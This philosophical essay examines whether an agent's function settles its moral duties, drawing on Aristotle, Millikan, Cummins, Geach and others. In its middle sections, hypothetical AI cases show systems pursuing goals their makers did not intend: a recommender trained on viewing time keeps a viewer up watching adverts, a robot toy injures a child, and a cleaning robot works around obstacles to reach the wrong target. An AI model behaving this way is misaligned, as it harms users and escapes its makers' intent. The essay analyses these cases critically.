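# Function-relative morality: does the purpose an agent was made for settle what it ought to do?

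## The claim and the four steps of the argument

Function-relative morality is the view that what an agent ought to do depends on what kind of thing it is, what it is for and where it lives. In a common example, the pieces of a chess set come alive. White can force a win by sacrificing a knight, but the knight knows it will be captured and refuses to move. The question is whether the knight is doing something wrong or is only a bad chess piece.

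A knight that won't move is certainly a bad chess piece, much as a knife that won't cut is a bad kitchen knife. A defender of function-relative morality holds that the knight also acts wrongly, because for a chess piece, acting rightly consists in playing its part in the game. On this view, the human rule against throwing lives away for sport applies only to humans. Someone who rejects the view could say that morality doesn't come into it, or that if it does, it supports the knight's refusal, since nobody is obliged to die for somebody else's game.

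A function-relativist denies that any single standard binds every agent. Kant thought the moral law binds every rational being simply because it is rational. A utilitarian tells every agent to bring about as much happiness as possible. Neither has to ask what an agent is for before working out what it ought to do, but a function-relativist thinks they both should.

The view allows for moral truths, so a knight that sincerely believes it may refuse can be mistaken. David Velleman, in LibreTexts' *Foundations for Moral Relativism*, requires any relativist to treat wrong-for-the-Mbuti (a people of the Congo rainforest) as a real kind of moral wrongness, just as being tall for an Mbuti is a real kind of tallness. A relativist who rejects universal morality without putting local moralities with real force in its place is a nihilist. This condition is hard to meet because, as Velleman notes, an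 ethnographer can report that one people permits a practice and another forbids it without putting pressure on anyone to do anything. Calling an act wrong-for-a-knight therefore has to do more than report a fact about knights.

### Function, maker's purpose and goal

A thing's *function* is what it is for. A heart pumps blood and also thumps, but only the pumping is its function. The *maker's purpose* is the use or result for which a designer made the thing. An *agent's goal* is what the agent itself aims at. These distinctions matter for a creature that wants things, but there is little need for them with a watch, because a watch has no goals and its function is normally what the watchmaker had in mind.

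A guard dog's goal can differ from her maker's purpose. Her breeder bred and trained her to keep strangers out of a yard, but she wants them to come in and scratch her ears. She guards the yard so badly that her owners give her to a cousin who runs a guesthouse. The cousin keeps her by the front door and pays for her food and vet because guests like her and come back. What is she for now?

Arguably, she is for greeting guests. If so, her function has changed from the one the breeder intended. It suits her goal but is distinct from it, since she is still the guesthouse's greeter on mornings when she would rather sleep. Someone who thinks that a thing's origin fixes its function permanently will reply that she is a guard dog, and a bad one. Philosophers have rival theories of where functions come from, which give different answers about cases like hers. Either way, a wag of her tail is a failure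 by the breeder's purpose, a success by the guesthouse's use of her, and simply a nice moment for her. Anyone who argues from what an agent is for to what it ought to do has to choose one of these standards and use it throughout.

### Three uses of "ought"

The word "ought" needs the same care. Compare three sentences:

- The clock ought to strike now.
- A player who wants to win ought to castle.
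- You ought to keep your promise.

Someone who says that the clock ought to strike now is usually predicting that it will, because it is noon and the clock works. The castling sentence is about means and ends. It recommends castling, which moves the king to safety beside a rook, as a way to win, but implies nothing about whether winning is worthwhile. The Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews review of Stephen Finlay's *Confusion of Tongues* gives another example: "Poison ought to be used in order to murder quietly." That may well be true, but it gives nobody a reason to poison anyone.

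The promise sentence has no "if you want" attached, so it applies to you even when breaking your word would suit you better. Even if the chess player wants to win, it doesn't follow that she ought to castle overall, because she may have promised to let her nephew win. The *authoritative ought* is the one that settles what an agent has most reason to do, all things considered. Moral oughts are the usual candidates. The ought in the castling sentence isn't authoritative unless something else makes winning worth pursuing.

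The clock sentence can also be heard as a complaint rather than a forecast, and the argument from functions starts from this second reading. Vaesen (2006), in *How Norms In Technology Ought To Be Interpreted*, imagines dropping a pen. It ought to fall, but if it hovered, he wouldn't call it a bad pen or complain to the manufacturer. When he tries to write with it and no ink comes out, "it ought to release ink" is a complaint. He then shows that we can make the complaint without the forecast. If you find your car with its lights still on and glowing dimly, you can say that it ought to start while fully expecting that it won't. In the same way, a person looking at a clock that broke last year can say at noon that it ought to strike.

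The complaint is sometimes really about the designer, who ought to have done better. But Vaesen's last example is a car that is merely old. Its manufacturer did nothing wrong, since all parts wear out, yet the car is still a poor one. This looks right, and it shows that people do judge things by a *functional standard*, the measure of success that a function supplies. It doesn't show that the car has any reason to meet that standard. A thing that does meet it is *good of its kind*: good as a pen, a car or a chess piece.

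### Absolute, universal and objective

Opponents of function-relative morality may want to defend an "absolute", "universal" or "objective" morality, and it is easy to treat these as one word. They mean different things. A standard is *universal* if it applies to every agent. It is *objective* if its truth doesn't depend on what anyone thinks or feels about it. *Absolute* is the opposite of relative: an absolute claim is true or false as it stands, without our having to add "for this group" or "by that standard". (In everyday talk an absolute rule is one without exceptions, such as never lying even to a murderer. That is a separate matter.)

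A claim can be both relative and objective. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Objectivity and Moral Relativism*, Richard Joyce gives the example of a man who is tall for a man but short for a professional basketball player. Whether he counts as tall depends on the comparison group, but not on anyone's opinion. Joyce also gives an example of the reverse, a claim that is subjective but not relative. If "good" meant "Caesar approves of it", goodness would depend entirely on Caesar's attitudes, but the same things would be good for everyone. Objectivity also differs from universality. The rule "The captain leaves the sinking ship last" binds only captains, but it may still be fully objective.

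Function-relative morality gives up universality because it makes moral truth relative to kinds of agent. It can still be objective, even when the function comes from a maker and so began as an idea in somebody's mind. Every car began that way too, and as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Anti-Realism* notes, cars don't need our thoughts to go on existing. A chess knight's function could be similar. People invented it, but a player's opinion during a game doesn't change how the knight moves.

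### Hume's gap, and why functions look like a bridge

The best-known obstacle to any argument of this sort comes from the eighteenth-century Scottish philosopher David Hume. In *An Observation which may be found of some importance*, a paragraph from his *Treatise of Human Nature*, Hume says that every moral system he had read begins with claims about what is or is not the case, concerning God's existence or human affairs, and then suddenly switches to "ought" and "ought not" in every sentence. He objected that "ought" expresses a new relation, and that a writer who derives it from premises that don't contain it has to explain how. He did not say outright that nobody could. Qu, in *Laying Down Hume's Law*, sorts most interpreters into those who think Hume ruled out only a strictly logical step from "is" to "ought" and those who think he merely raised a difficulty that can be overcome. Qu argues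 that Hume ruled out every kind of inference from one to the other. Even on the mildest reading, the argument about chess pieces has to explain how it gets from "this knight is for playing chess" to "this knight ought to move".

Functions seem to connect facts to evaluations. What a thing is for looks like a plain fact, which anyone can discover by asking who built it and how people use it. Yet whoever knows what it is for also knows what would count as the thing doing well or badly. In *After Virtue* (1981), Alasdair MacIntyre gave the example of inferring "this is a bad watch" from "this watch is inaccurate". He held that the premise is factual, the conclusion evaluative and the argument valid, because nobody can say what a watch is without saying what a good watch is. He added that "man" works the same way for Aristotle, who thought that human beings as such have a characteristic work,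 beyond being a parent or a sea captain, and that a good human being does it well.

Vallicella objects in *After MacIntyre* that the premise already contains a value judgment. The argument needs an unstated premise, that every inaccurate watch is a bad watch, and MacIntyre gets it by including goodness in his definition of "watch". Vallicella adds that if accuracy were part of what it is to be a watch, no one could ever repair a watch, since a watch that needed repair wouldn't be a watch.

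The point about repairs is weaker than it looks, because a functional definition requires only that a watch be for telling the time, not that it succeed. Vallicella's own dictionary definition calls a watch a timepiece, which is already a description of its function. The charge of smuggling is harder to answer. If "it is for telling the time" includes "and it ought to", MacIntyre never crossed Hume's gap between "is" and "ought", because his premise already contained an "ought". Vallicella concedes that this may be a standoff, since his objection assumes the split between fact and value that an Aristotelian rejects.

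Even if MacIntyre wins that exchange, he has established only that "this is a bad watch". Unlike a watch, the living knight has decisions to make. It can agree that it is a bad chess piece and still want to know why it should die for a checkmate.

### The argument in full

To get from the knight's function to the knight's duty takes four steps.

1. The agent has a function.
2. The function sets a standard for its kind.
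3. The agent ought to meet that standard.
4. That ought is the moral one, and no standard common to all agents overrules it.

The conclusion is that what an agent morally ought to do depends on its function, and that agents with different functions can have different moral duties, with no higher standard that applies to all of them.

In the knight's case, the first step is that it is for playing chess. The second is that a good knight goes where the player sends it. The third is that this knight ought to go, and the fourth is that it *morally* ought to go, whatever human morality implies about sacrifice. An agent's surroundings affect the standard in the second step, because the same function can require different acts in different places. For example, guarding a flock may require fighting off wolves in one place and keeping sheep off a motorway in another.

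A critic can reject the argument at any of its four steps. At step one, she can deny that the agent has a function at all, as Sartre did for human beings, who he thought exist first and make themselves into something afterwards. At step two, she can accept the function but deny that it supplies a genuine standard, since calling something a function may only describe how it came about or how people use it. At step three, she can grant that the knight is a bad chess piece but deny that this gives it any reason to move. At step four, she can grant that the knight has a reason but deny that the reason is moral, or hold that a standard binding on everyone outweighs it.

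The whole argument fails without step one, but a defender who gives up only the last part of step four still has a view close to common sense, that captains and doctors have special duties because of what they are there to do, within a morality they share with everyone else.

The meaning of "ought" changes in step three. In step two it means only what it means for the broken clock. If it still means that in step three, then step three is true but says nothing new, only that the knight falls short as a chess piece. If it means what it means for the promise, step three needs an argument. Joseph Raz and Jonathan Dancy, two philosophers whom Vaesen discusses, tie all norms to reasons for human action. On Dancy's account, "a knife ought to be sharp" is normative only if it favours some further action, such as an engineer's making sharper knives. That is reasonable for knives. It is less convincing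 for a chess piece with a mind, which can have reasons of its own, and the question becomes whether its function is one of them.

Step four needs its second half because different duties alone prove very little. Harman (1978), in *What is Moral Relativism?*, points out that Jack ought to drive on the left in England and Mary on the right in France, and that nobody needs relativism to explain the difference. Both may be subject to one principle, to drive on the side set by law and custom. What morality demands of two agents really differs only if no further demand on both of them explains, given their different situations, why one has the duty and the other doesn't. This condition is an obvious worry for a function-relativist, because "Do what you are for" sounds a lot like a rule for everybody.

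The difficulty of each step also depends on what "function" means in it. If it means the maker's purpose, step one is easy, because somebody carved the knight to play chess with, but step three is hard, because it isn't clear why the carver's plans should matter to the knight. If it means the agent's own goal, step three gets easier, because creatures usually have some reason to pursue what they want. But this knight wants to live, so the argument would then imply that it ought to stay where it is. A defender who relies on the carver's plans at step one and the knight's wishes at step three has changed the meaning of "function" partway through the argument.

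## Step one: what gives a thing a function

A function-relativist needs an account of where functions come from in order to use "function" in the same sense throughout. The four relevant kinds of account trace a thing's function to what its maker intended, what has kept things like it around, what it contributes to a larger system, or how people use it. On all four, a kitchen knife's function is cutting, but they give different answers for stranger things.

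They also disagree about failure, which matters more for the argument. Step two needs a standard that a thing can fall short of. If a knife were for cutting only as long as it cut, no knife could fail at its function. So a useful account has to allow for *malfunction*, where a thing has a function but doesn't perform it. Burelli (2019), in *Norms from Nature*, distinguishes this from having no function. An animal that goes blind still has eyes that are for seeing, but a species that has lived in dark caves for many generations may have leftover eyes that are no longer for anything, so they aren't malfunctioning when they don't see.

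### The maker's intention

On the simplest account, a thing's function is whatever its maker meant it to do. Burelli describes someone who wants to cut things and so sharpens a thin rock and fixes it to a wooden shaft. The result is for cutting because its maker meant it to cut. If he is clumsy and it won't cut anything, he has still made a knife, but a very bad one. This account therefore easily allows for malfunction, even in things that could never have worked, such as a perpetual motion machine that its inventor meant to run forever.

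The account has trouble with things that have no maker. Before Darwin, people could say that God designed the heart to pump blood, but a biologist who leaves God out needs another explanation of the heart's function. Cummins (1975), in *Functional Analysis*, describes a lump of stone that fell from a ruined building, stuck in a mosaic, and has served local people as the pointer of a sundial for centuries. He thinks, plausibly, that its function is to tell the time, although nobody put it there for that purpose. A defender could reply that the local people's intentions give the stone its function, but then function would depend on users instead of makers.

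### Selection history

In the 1970s the philosopher Larry Wright suggested finding a thing's function by looking at why it is there. In Burelli's statement of Wright's formula, the function of X is to do Z if X is there because it does Z and Z results from X being there. Hearts are there because they pump blood, and the pumping results from their being there. The formula rules out thumping as a function because it isn't why animals have hearts. Godfrey-Smith (1993), in *Functions*, credits Wright's 1973 article with redirecting the whole debate, and adds that much later work refined Wright's idea, including some by people who denied doing so.

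Neander (2022), in *Functions as Selected Effects*, a paper that first appeared in 1991, defends the biological version. The proper function of a trait is the effect for which natural selection favoured it. Millikan (1989), in *In Defense of Proper Functions*, restates a broader definition from her 1984 book, which also covers customs, words, learned behaviour and tools. Roughly, a thing has F as a proper function if it meets one of two conditions:

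- It is a copy of earlier things that did F, and it exists partly because they did.
- Something whose own function was to get F done produced it as a means of doing F.

The second condition covers new inventions. The first can opener wasn't a copy of anything, but somebody made it to open cans, and Millikan thinks human intentions have functions of their own. This brings the selection account close to the intention account. *Edmond Goblot's (1858-1935) Selected Effects Theory of Function* (Garson 2020) describes how Goblot, a French philosopher, had already joined the two accounts at the start of the twentieth century by counting intelligent design as a kind of selection alongside natural selection.

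The purpose an inventor had for a thing can still differ from the reason people keep making it. Pipe cleaners were invented to clean pipes, but suppose factories now make them only because children bend them into animals.

Cummins objects that natural selection can't explain why an animal has the parts it has. The animal's genes explain that, and mutations alter genes whether or not the result is useful. Selection only eliminates the failures. He is right that selection doesn't explain how the first heart arose. But Burelli, drawing on Philip Pettit, suggests that a function can explain why something lasts rather than how it began. Hearts exist today because earlier hearts pumped, and that is enough for Wright's formula.

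Selection accounts also seem to explain malfunction easily. A diseased heart is for pumping because its ancestors pumped, even if it can no longer pump. Burelli says that, in the same way, a microwave he uses as a sock drawer is still for heating food. But Paul Sheldon Davies argued that selection accounts make malfunction impossible. If a heart must have the ability that selection favoured, then muscle that has lost it isn't a heart, so it can't be a bad one. Vallicella raises a similar worry about broken watches. Sullivan-Bissett thinks the objection calls for an amendment, and proposes two conditions for belonging to a functional kind that a trait can meet even when it fails to perform its function. Some amendment of this sort should work, since a diseased heart has the same ancestry as a healthy one and grew in the same place.

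### Swampman

The best-known problem for the selection account is a being with no history. Donald Davidson imagined lightning striking a swamp and, by chance, producing an exact physical duplicate of him, which philosophers call Swampman. Millikan discusses a similar case, in which a molecule-for-molecule double of you has just come together by accident. Its heart beats, and it scratches where it itches. But on her definition, its heart isn't for pumping and its scratching isn't for anything, because the double wasn't copied from anything and nothing with a purpose produced it.

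Millikan thinks the double's heart isn't for pumping blood, though most people would say it is. She compares their mistake to taking fool's gold for gold. She wants to say what functions really are, as a chemist does in saying that water is H₂O, rather than capture how people use the word "function". In the real world, anything as intricate as a heart has the right sort of history, so its intricacy is good evidence that it has a function. But intricacy doesn't give it that function, just as litmus paper turning red is evidence of acid but doesn't make a liquid acidic.

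That reply is reasonable if the question is what biologists are studying, but it helps a function-relativist less. If duties came from selected functions, Swampman would have no duties, although nobody could tell him apart from a man who had many. His heart could also stop and kill him without malfunctioning. The function-relativist cannot dismiss the case as too far-fetched, since her own favourite example is a chess set that comes to life.

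Burelli gives the example of a polar bear born with extra sweat glands, which would kill it in the Arctic but keep it alive when someone moves it to the equator. On the selection account, the glands have no function yet. They will acquire one in later generations if the bear breeds and the trait spreads because it helps. So a new trait has no function at first, however well it works, unless somebody designed it.

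### Contribution to a larger system

Cummins leaves history out. He starts from a system that can do something complicated and asks how it manages. Suppose the system S can do G. A part x has the function of doing F in S, relative to some analysis of how S does G, if two things are true:

- x is able to do F in S.
- The analysis correctly explains how S does G, partly by appealing to x's ability to do F.

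His clearest example is an assembly line. We explain how the line makes its product by dividing the work into tasks, and a worker's function is her task in that explanation. If the line makes several products, she may have a different function for each.

This account easily handles Swampman, whose heart has a function as soon as it helps to explain how his blood circulates. It also handles the case of a small organ that pumps surplus water out of single-celled creatures in fresh water. Some of their relatives in the sea have the same organ, almost certainly for the same evolutionary reasons, but have no surplus water to remove. Cummins concludes that the organ can't have the same function in both groups.

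Cummins argues that talk of functions is worthwhile only where the parts are much simpler than what the whole does and different in kind from it, so that the parts' organisation explains most of what the whole does. He admits that this is a matter of degree. This is his answer to the objection that his account could give anything a function. For example, the heart's thump helps to explain the noise the circulatory system makes, which might suggest that the heart is for making noise. But this explains a noise by smaller noises, so it hardly meets his condition.

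Malfunction is a bigger problem. The definition requires that x be *able* to do F, so a part that can't do F doesn't have F as its function. Millikan's counterexample is a can opener that won't open cans. Opening cans is still its function, which is why we call it a can opener. She also points out that clouds, on Cummins's definition, have the function of making rain in the water cycle, although they aren't for anything. A cloud that passes over without raining hasn't done badly. Cummins allows that someone thinking of a designer's intentions can properly say that a device's function is to prevent accidents even though it can't prevent any. He sets this use aside because the scientific explanations that interest him don't need it.

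As a defender might point out, analysing a working assembly line can show us when a worker isn't doing what their station requires, but only if we treat the working line as the way things should be. We could equally well analyse how a broken line produces scrap, and in that analysis the idle worker would be making an important contribution to producing it.

Another problem with applying this account to agents is that it gives a thing a function only as part of something larger. A bee has a function in its hive and an employee has one in a company, but a hermit may have none. Someone who belongs to both a choir and a gang of burglars has at least two.

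### Use and shared plans

Cummins notes in a footnote that regular use can give a thing a function. If he always sharpens his knives on a certain stone, the stone is for sharpening knives. The philosophers of technology Wybo Houkes and Pieter Vermaas developed a theory of artefacts around the *use plan*, a way of using a thing to reach a goal. Franssen explains in *The normativity of artefacts* that the plan specifies what to do with the thing and the circumstances and skills required, whether or not anyone has written them down. This helps to separate a thing's failures from its user's. It isn't a fault in a clinical thermometer that it can't measure the heat of an oven, or in a chainsaw that a ten-year-old can't control it.

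Franssen analyses malfunction in terms of users' reasons. On his account, to say that a drill is malfunctioning is to say that its features give people a reason not to use it for drilling. They may still have reason to use it for something else. In his example, a burnt-out iron makes an excellent paperweight, and a better one than a working iron, because nobody will need it for ironing.

The troublesome case is a stone that someone picks up to hammer in a peg. If the stone cracks after a few blows, Franssen notes, we don't readily say that it is malfunctioning, though we would say so of a real hammer whose handle broke. He concludes that only things people have designed and made can malfunction. That seems too strict, because if an earthquake tilted the accidental sundial so that it ran an hour slow, the people who relied on it would surely say that it had gone wrong. They have a settled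 way of reading it that they teach their children, whereas the person with the peg has only just picked up the stone. It seems that a thing nobody designed can malfunction if people share a lasting plan for using it, even if a passing use isn't enough.

Shared use has an awkward consequence for agents, though. Imagine an accountant who once fixed the office printer. Everyone now fetches him whenever it jams, and new staff learn on their first day to ask him. By the standard of shared use, fixing the printer is now his function, and he is malfunctioning when he fails to fix it. He may object that nobody asked whether he wanted this function.

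### One program, several functions

Some engineers build a program to help people find films they will enjoy. Because enjoyment is hard to measure, they train the program on viewing time, keeping only the changes that make people watch for longer. The company that owns the program uses its recommendations to sell advertising, which it shows between films.

At ten one evening, the program can recommend to a tired viewer either a short film she will love, after which she will go to bed, or a mediocre series that will keep her on the sofa until two in the morning, watching adverts and regretting it.

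| Source of the function | What the program is for | Recommending the short film | Recommending the series |
|---|---|---|---|
| Engineers' intention | Finding films people enjoy | Success | Failure |
| Selection in training | Lengthening viewing time | Failure | Success |
| Contribution to the company's income | Holding an audience for adverts | Contributes little, but isn't a failure | Contributes a lot |
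| Owners' use | Selling advertising | Failure | Success |
| Viewers' use | Choosing something good to watch | Success | Failure |

The company might point out that these functions often fit together, much as a car's fuel pump serves the engine and the engine serves the driver. Good recommendations keep people watching, and an audience brings in advertisers. But on this evening the program can't fulfill every function in the table, so anyone who wants to know what it ought to recommend needs to know which function to use.

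Even a single account of function may give the program more than one. If function comes from use, the program has two conflicting functions, because owners and viewers both have settled plans for using it. On the selection account, if training counts as selection, the program is for lengthening viewing time. But by Millikan's second condition it also inherits a function from the engineers, who produced it to find enjoyable films. Cummins's account gives it as many functions as there are systems it helps to explain, including the viewer's household.

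### Whose goals does a trained system have?

In *Human Goals are Constitutive of Agency in Artificial Intelligence (AI)*, Popa argues that an AI system has goals only through the goals of humans. She starts from a modest idea of agency, on which an agent is distinct from its surroundings and does something by itself in line with a goal or norm. Animals qualify, with survival and reproduction as their goals. Some machines qualify too, but their goals belong to the people who design and approve the machines. A program that monitors someone's mental health might learn for itself which messages are warning signs and set its own sub-goals, but the goal of getting people help would still be its designers'. Popa grants that training resembles natural selection, in that more successful behaviours survive, but points out that a human design guides training.

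The difficult cases are systems that learn to do something their makers didn't want. Popa considers a Mars rover that learns better ways of exploring and drives into a hole, a mental health monitor that decides too early that a patient has recovered, and a robot toy that learns to race around the flat and injures a child. She judges all three by human purposes. The rover can no longer explore, and the monitor has failed to monitor the patient properly. The toy is a harder case, because it may have been entertaining the child, as its makers intended. So Popa adds that a machine also shouldn't undermine background norms such as safety.

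Her main concern is responsibility, and the view handles it well. The toy's unexpected behaviour doesn't excuse the people who designed and sold it. It is less clear that the view is right about the machine's own goals.

Suppose a company trains a robot to clean floors by rewarding it for the dust it collects. In the training building, dust always gathers under the windows. The company then moves the robot to a building where dust gathers in the kitchen, but the robot still heads for the windows, pushing chairs out of the way and finding another route when someone shuts a door. We can tell that it is failing because we know it is for cleaning floors. But it is trying to reach the windows, a goal nobody wanted it to have, and we need to know that to predict where it will go next.

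Reaching the windows no longer serves a further goal, as a sub-goal is supposed to, so calling it a sub-goal doesn't help Popa. She accepts that behaving as if it were following a goal may be enough for a machine to count as a minimal agent, and this robot behaves as if its goal were to reach the windows. She therefore can't dismiss the goal by saying that the robot only behaves *as if* it had it. People caused the robot to behave this way, but the goal can still be its own, just as a girl's musical ambition is her own even if it came from parents who brought her up to love the violin.

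Popa's claim is more convincing as an account of the maker's purpose than of an agent's goal. Human goals can settle what a system is for, even while it does something else. Cummins noticed this possibility in 1975, when he listed complex computers among the things whose real and intended functions might differ. If human goals do settle the function, we still have to ask whose goals, because the engineers, owners and viewers want different things from the film program.

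### Choosing an account

Step one requires a function definite enough to distinguish success from failure, and a reason for preferring the account that supplies it. Cummins's account can't supply such a function by itself, because it doesn't allow for failure unless we decide separately how the system ought to run. The other accounts do allow for failure, and people have good reasons for using each of them. A biologist who wants to know why animals have kidneys will look at selection, while someone repairing an old radio will want to know what its designer intended. But neither is asking what the kidney or the radio ought to do, all things considered. A function-relativist needs a reason for choosing an account that bears on that question, and she needs it before she knows which duties the account implies. Otherwise the film company can choose the owners' use, a consumer group can choose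 the engineers' intention, and each can claim that the program's function supports its position.

Explaining function by shared use has some merit for agents that can change their work. It explains how a failed guard dog can become a good greeter without generations of selection, while still allowing that she could greet guests badly. But it also implies that an agent's users decide what it is for, as in the accountant's case.

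A defender could instead accept every function an agent has. She would then need a way to rank them when they conflict, and taking the ranking from one of the competing functions would favour that function from the start. Or she could limit her view to agents on which the accounts agree. An ordinary chess knight is a good candidate, since its carver made it for chess, carvers keep copying the design because people play chess with it, and it has a settled role in the game. Step one can succeed for a piece like that, but this doesn't show that it can for the dog at the guesthouse or the program choosing between the film and the series.

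## Step two: from a function to a standard

Step two takes a thing's function as agreed and derives a standard that things of its kind can meet or miss. People do this with tools without noticing. If pruning knives are for pruning vines, then a pruning knife that mangles vines is a poor one. It is much less clear that the same inference works for human beings, or for anything else that can ask what it is for.

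### Plato's pruning knife

In Plato's *Republic*, Socrates says that a thing's function is what only it can do, or what it does better than anything else. We can see only with our eyes, so seeing is their function. We could cut a vine branch with a dagger or a chisel, but a pruning knife made for the job does it better, so cutting vine branches is the knife's function.

Taken strictly, this definition means that pruning knives would lose their function as soon as somebody invented a better tool for pruning vines. That can't be right. The fact that someone made the knife for pruning explains its function better than its advantage over daggers does.

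Socrates adds that anything with a function also has a *virtue*, a quality that enables it to do its work well. Sharpness is a knife's virtue in this sense, though the knife deserves no praise for it. The soul's function is to deliberate, take charge of things and live, and its virtue is justice. So a just soul lives well, and whoever lives well is happy.

Thrasymachus, who has been arguing that injustice is to a person's advantage, gives in at this point, but he didn't have to. It is obvious how sharpness helps a knife to cut, but Socrates doesn't show how justice helps a soul to live. He relies on something Thrasymachus conceded earlier. "Living well" is also ambiguous, because it can mean living decently or living comfortably, and a successful crook may live comfortably without living decently. Socrates admits at the end of the book that he has been arguing about whether justice makes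 people happy before finding out what justice is.

### Aristotle's function argument

Aristotle develops the idea in the *Nicomachean Ethics* (book I, chapter 7). He thinks everyone will agree that happiness is the highest good, but that this is a platitude until we know what happiness consists in. He looks for the answer in the human function. The argument goes roughly like this:

1. If something has a function, its good lies in performing that function well.
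2. Human beings have a function.
3. Their function must be something distinctive of them.
4. Plants also feed and grow, and animals also perceive, but only human beings reason and act on reasons.
5. So the human function is rational activity.
6. To perform an activity well is to perform it with the virtue that belongs to it.
7. So the human good is rational activity in accordance with virtue.

The first premise is step two of the argument for function-relative morality. Aristotle's examples are flute-players and sculptors. LibreTexts' *The Function Argument* adds a chair, which is good if it fits the curve of the sitter's bottom and doesn't collapse.

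But the premise treats two kinds of good as one. Korsgaard's *The Human Good* distinguishes a thing's being good of its kind from what is good *for* it, which is whatever helps keep it able to perform its function. Sharpness makes a knife good of its kind, and oil is good for it. A bodyguard who takes a bullet for her client has been an excellent bodyguard, but she hasn't benefited from it. Aristotle's topic is happiness, which is supposed to be good for the person who has it, but we seem to learn from a function only what a good person would be like.

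Critics say the argument contains a fallacious inference. Lee, in *The Function Argument in the Eudemian Ethics*, reconstructs the version in Aristotle's other main work on ethics and argues that it avoids the problem because it reaches its definition of happiness without mentioning a human function. This defense doesn't help someone who wants to base an agent's duties on what the agent is for.

### Carpenters, eyes and forgers

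Aristotle's inference that human beings have a function is poor. He asks whether carpenters and cobblers could have a function while human beings have none, and whether eyes, hands and feet could have functions while the whole person has none. But every member of an orchestra plays an instrument, and the orchestra doesn't play a further instrument of its own. A carpenter has a function because she took up a trade that is useful to other people, and an eye has one because it serves the animal it belongs to. Nobody takes up being human as a trade, and a person isn't an organ of some larger animal.

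The premise about distinctiveness is weak too. Human beings are the only animals that forge signatures, but nobody concludes that living well consists in forging them skillfully. Distinctiveness also depends on what other species exist. If astronomers discovered another species that reasons, rational activity would no longer be distinctive of human beings, but its importance to us would not change.

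In *Aristotle's Function Argument*, Korsgaard (2008) answers both objections by giving "function" a different meaning. She takes Aristotle to mean how a thing does what it does, rather than its purpose. In one of her examples, people use radios to hear music, follow the news and get early warning of emergencies, but a radio's function in this sense is, roughly, to make electromagnetic waves audible. Human beings eat, build houses and bring up children, and they do all these things by making rational choices.

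On this reading, human beings have a function because they plainly have a characteristic way of going about things. They don't need a trade or a maker. Forgery isn't a rival candidate for the human function, because it is just one more thing that people do by choosing. Discovering other reasoners wouldn't change that function either.

This is a good defence of Aristotle, but a function-relativist can't easily use it, because she wants duties to depend on what an agent is *for*, and Korsgaard has separated that from how the agent works. The dog at the guesthouse works in the same way whether its job is to guard the place or to greet people. If a chess knight could weigh reasons for moving, it would have the same function in Korsgaard's sense as the player moving it, so the same standard, choosing well, would apply to both.

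Rachel Barney's 2008 article *Aristotle's Argument for a Human Function* defends the passage about the craftsmen as a real argument rather than a loose analogy. One way to develop such a defence is to start from the fact that nobody is only a carpenter. People take up carpentry as part of living a human life, so we can ask whether it is a good thing for this person to be doing, and when she ought to stop work for the day. If trades can be judged by their place in some wider human activity, there must be such a thing as doing that activity well.

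That makes it plausible that human life has some standard beyond those of the trades. But it doesn't show that this standard comes from a function, since a carpenter might go home simply because she misses her children. The more successful this defence is, the weaker function-relative morality looks, because the defence makes the standards of particular roles subordinate to one that all human beings share.

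Even if rational activity is the human function, Aristotle still has to explain why reasoning well would involve being brave and honest, since a swindler can reason brilliantly. Korsgaard (2008), in *Aristotle on Function and Virtue*, asks how the moral virtues could contribute to rational activity, and her account of rational action suggests part of an answer. She thinks a rational action expresses the agent's view of what is worth doing for the sake of what. So a swindler who is clever about means, but has never considered whether a yacht is worth ruining a hundred pensioners, isn't exercising his reason very well. That seems right, but it doesn't address the swindler who has thought about it carefully and decided that the yacht is worth it.

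### "Good" needs a noun

Aristotle's first premise treats being good as being good at something or good as something. Geach defended this view in *Good and Evil* (1956) by looking at how the word "good" works. Suppose you can see that a distant object is red, and a colour-blind friend with sharper eyes can see that it is a car. Together, you know that it is a red car. You couldn't learn that it was a good car by having one of you see that it was good and the other see that it was a car. In this respect "good" works like "big". A big flea isn't a big animal, because "big" here means big for a flea.

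Geach concludes that nothing is simply good or bad. We can't tell what someone means by "Seggie is good" until we know whether Seggie is a man, a dog or a Highland stream. Some nouns have too little content to make the meaning clear. Geach thinks it is senseless to ask whether Caesar's murder was a good or bad *event*, although it was a bad thing to happen to a living organism and a good fate for a man who wanted people to worship him.

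Geach argues that "good" has one meaning, even though good knives are sharp and good stomachs digest food. He compares it to "the square of", which has one meaning even though there is no single number you can multiply every number by to get its square. Once you have the number, its square is fixed. Similarly, once we know that a hygrometer is for measuring humidity, which hygrometers are good is a matter of fact, whatever anyone's tastes. Calling someone a good burglar also describes him, and recommends him only to people who are looking for a burglar.

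This is a very strong case for step two for hygrometers and burglars. R. M. Hare, an Oxford philosopher who thought "good" was mainly for commending things, replied to Geach in 1957. He accepted that "good knife" has a fairly definite descriptive content but credited this to the word "knife", which nobody fully understands without knowing that knives are for cutting. By contrast, a person can know which creatures are men without thinking that men are for anything, so she can't learn from the word "man" what a good man is. Similarly, a buyer can learn what to look for from the word "racehorse" but not much from "horse".

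Geach had already admitted that it is much harder to get from "man" to "good man" than to do the same with tools. He thought the difficulty could be overcome, but he didn't try to do so in that paper. Hare seems right about "man", at least for anyone who doesn't already agree with Aristotle that human beings have a function.

Hare's point is less of a problem for function-relative morality than for Geach, because "chess piece" and "guard dog" do name functions. But most agents fall under several nouns, and this is a problem for the function-relativist. The living knight is a chess piece and also a creature with a mind, and a good chess piece may not be a good creature with a mind. Geach noticed similarly that a chess move is a human act, but a good chess move isn't necessarily a good human act. For example, a winning move may break a player's promise to let her nephew win. Anyone who judges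 the knight as a chess piece therefore has to explain why she chose that noun.

### The sea-captain

In 1960 the logician Arthur Prior published an inference that seems to derive an "ought" from the fact that a man is a sea-captain. The conclusion is that he ought to do whatever a sea-captain ought to do. MacIntyre used the inference in *After Virtue*.

The conclusion contains an "ought" and the premise doesn't, so this looks like a counterexample to the rule that people usually attribute to Hume. The inference is also valid. If every sea-captain ought to post a lookout, then this man ought to post one, since he is a sea-captain. The same goes for anything else that every sea-captain ought to do, so the premise can't be true while the conclusion is false.

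However, the inference would still be valid if sea-captains had no duties, because its conclusion means only that if there is something every sea-captain ought to do, this man ought to do it. Its validity doesn't depend on functions. We could replace "sea-captain" with "pickpocket" or "person born in March" and it would still be valid, although nobody thinks that being born in March gives a person a function.

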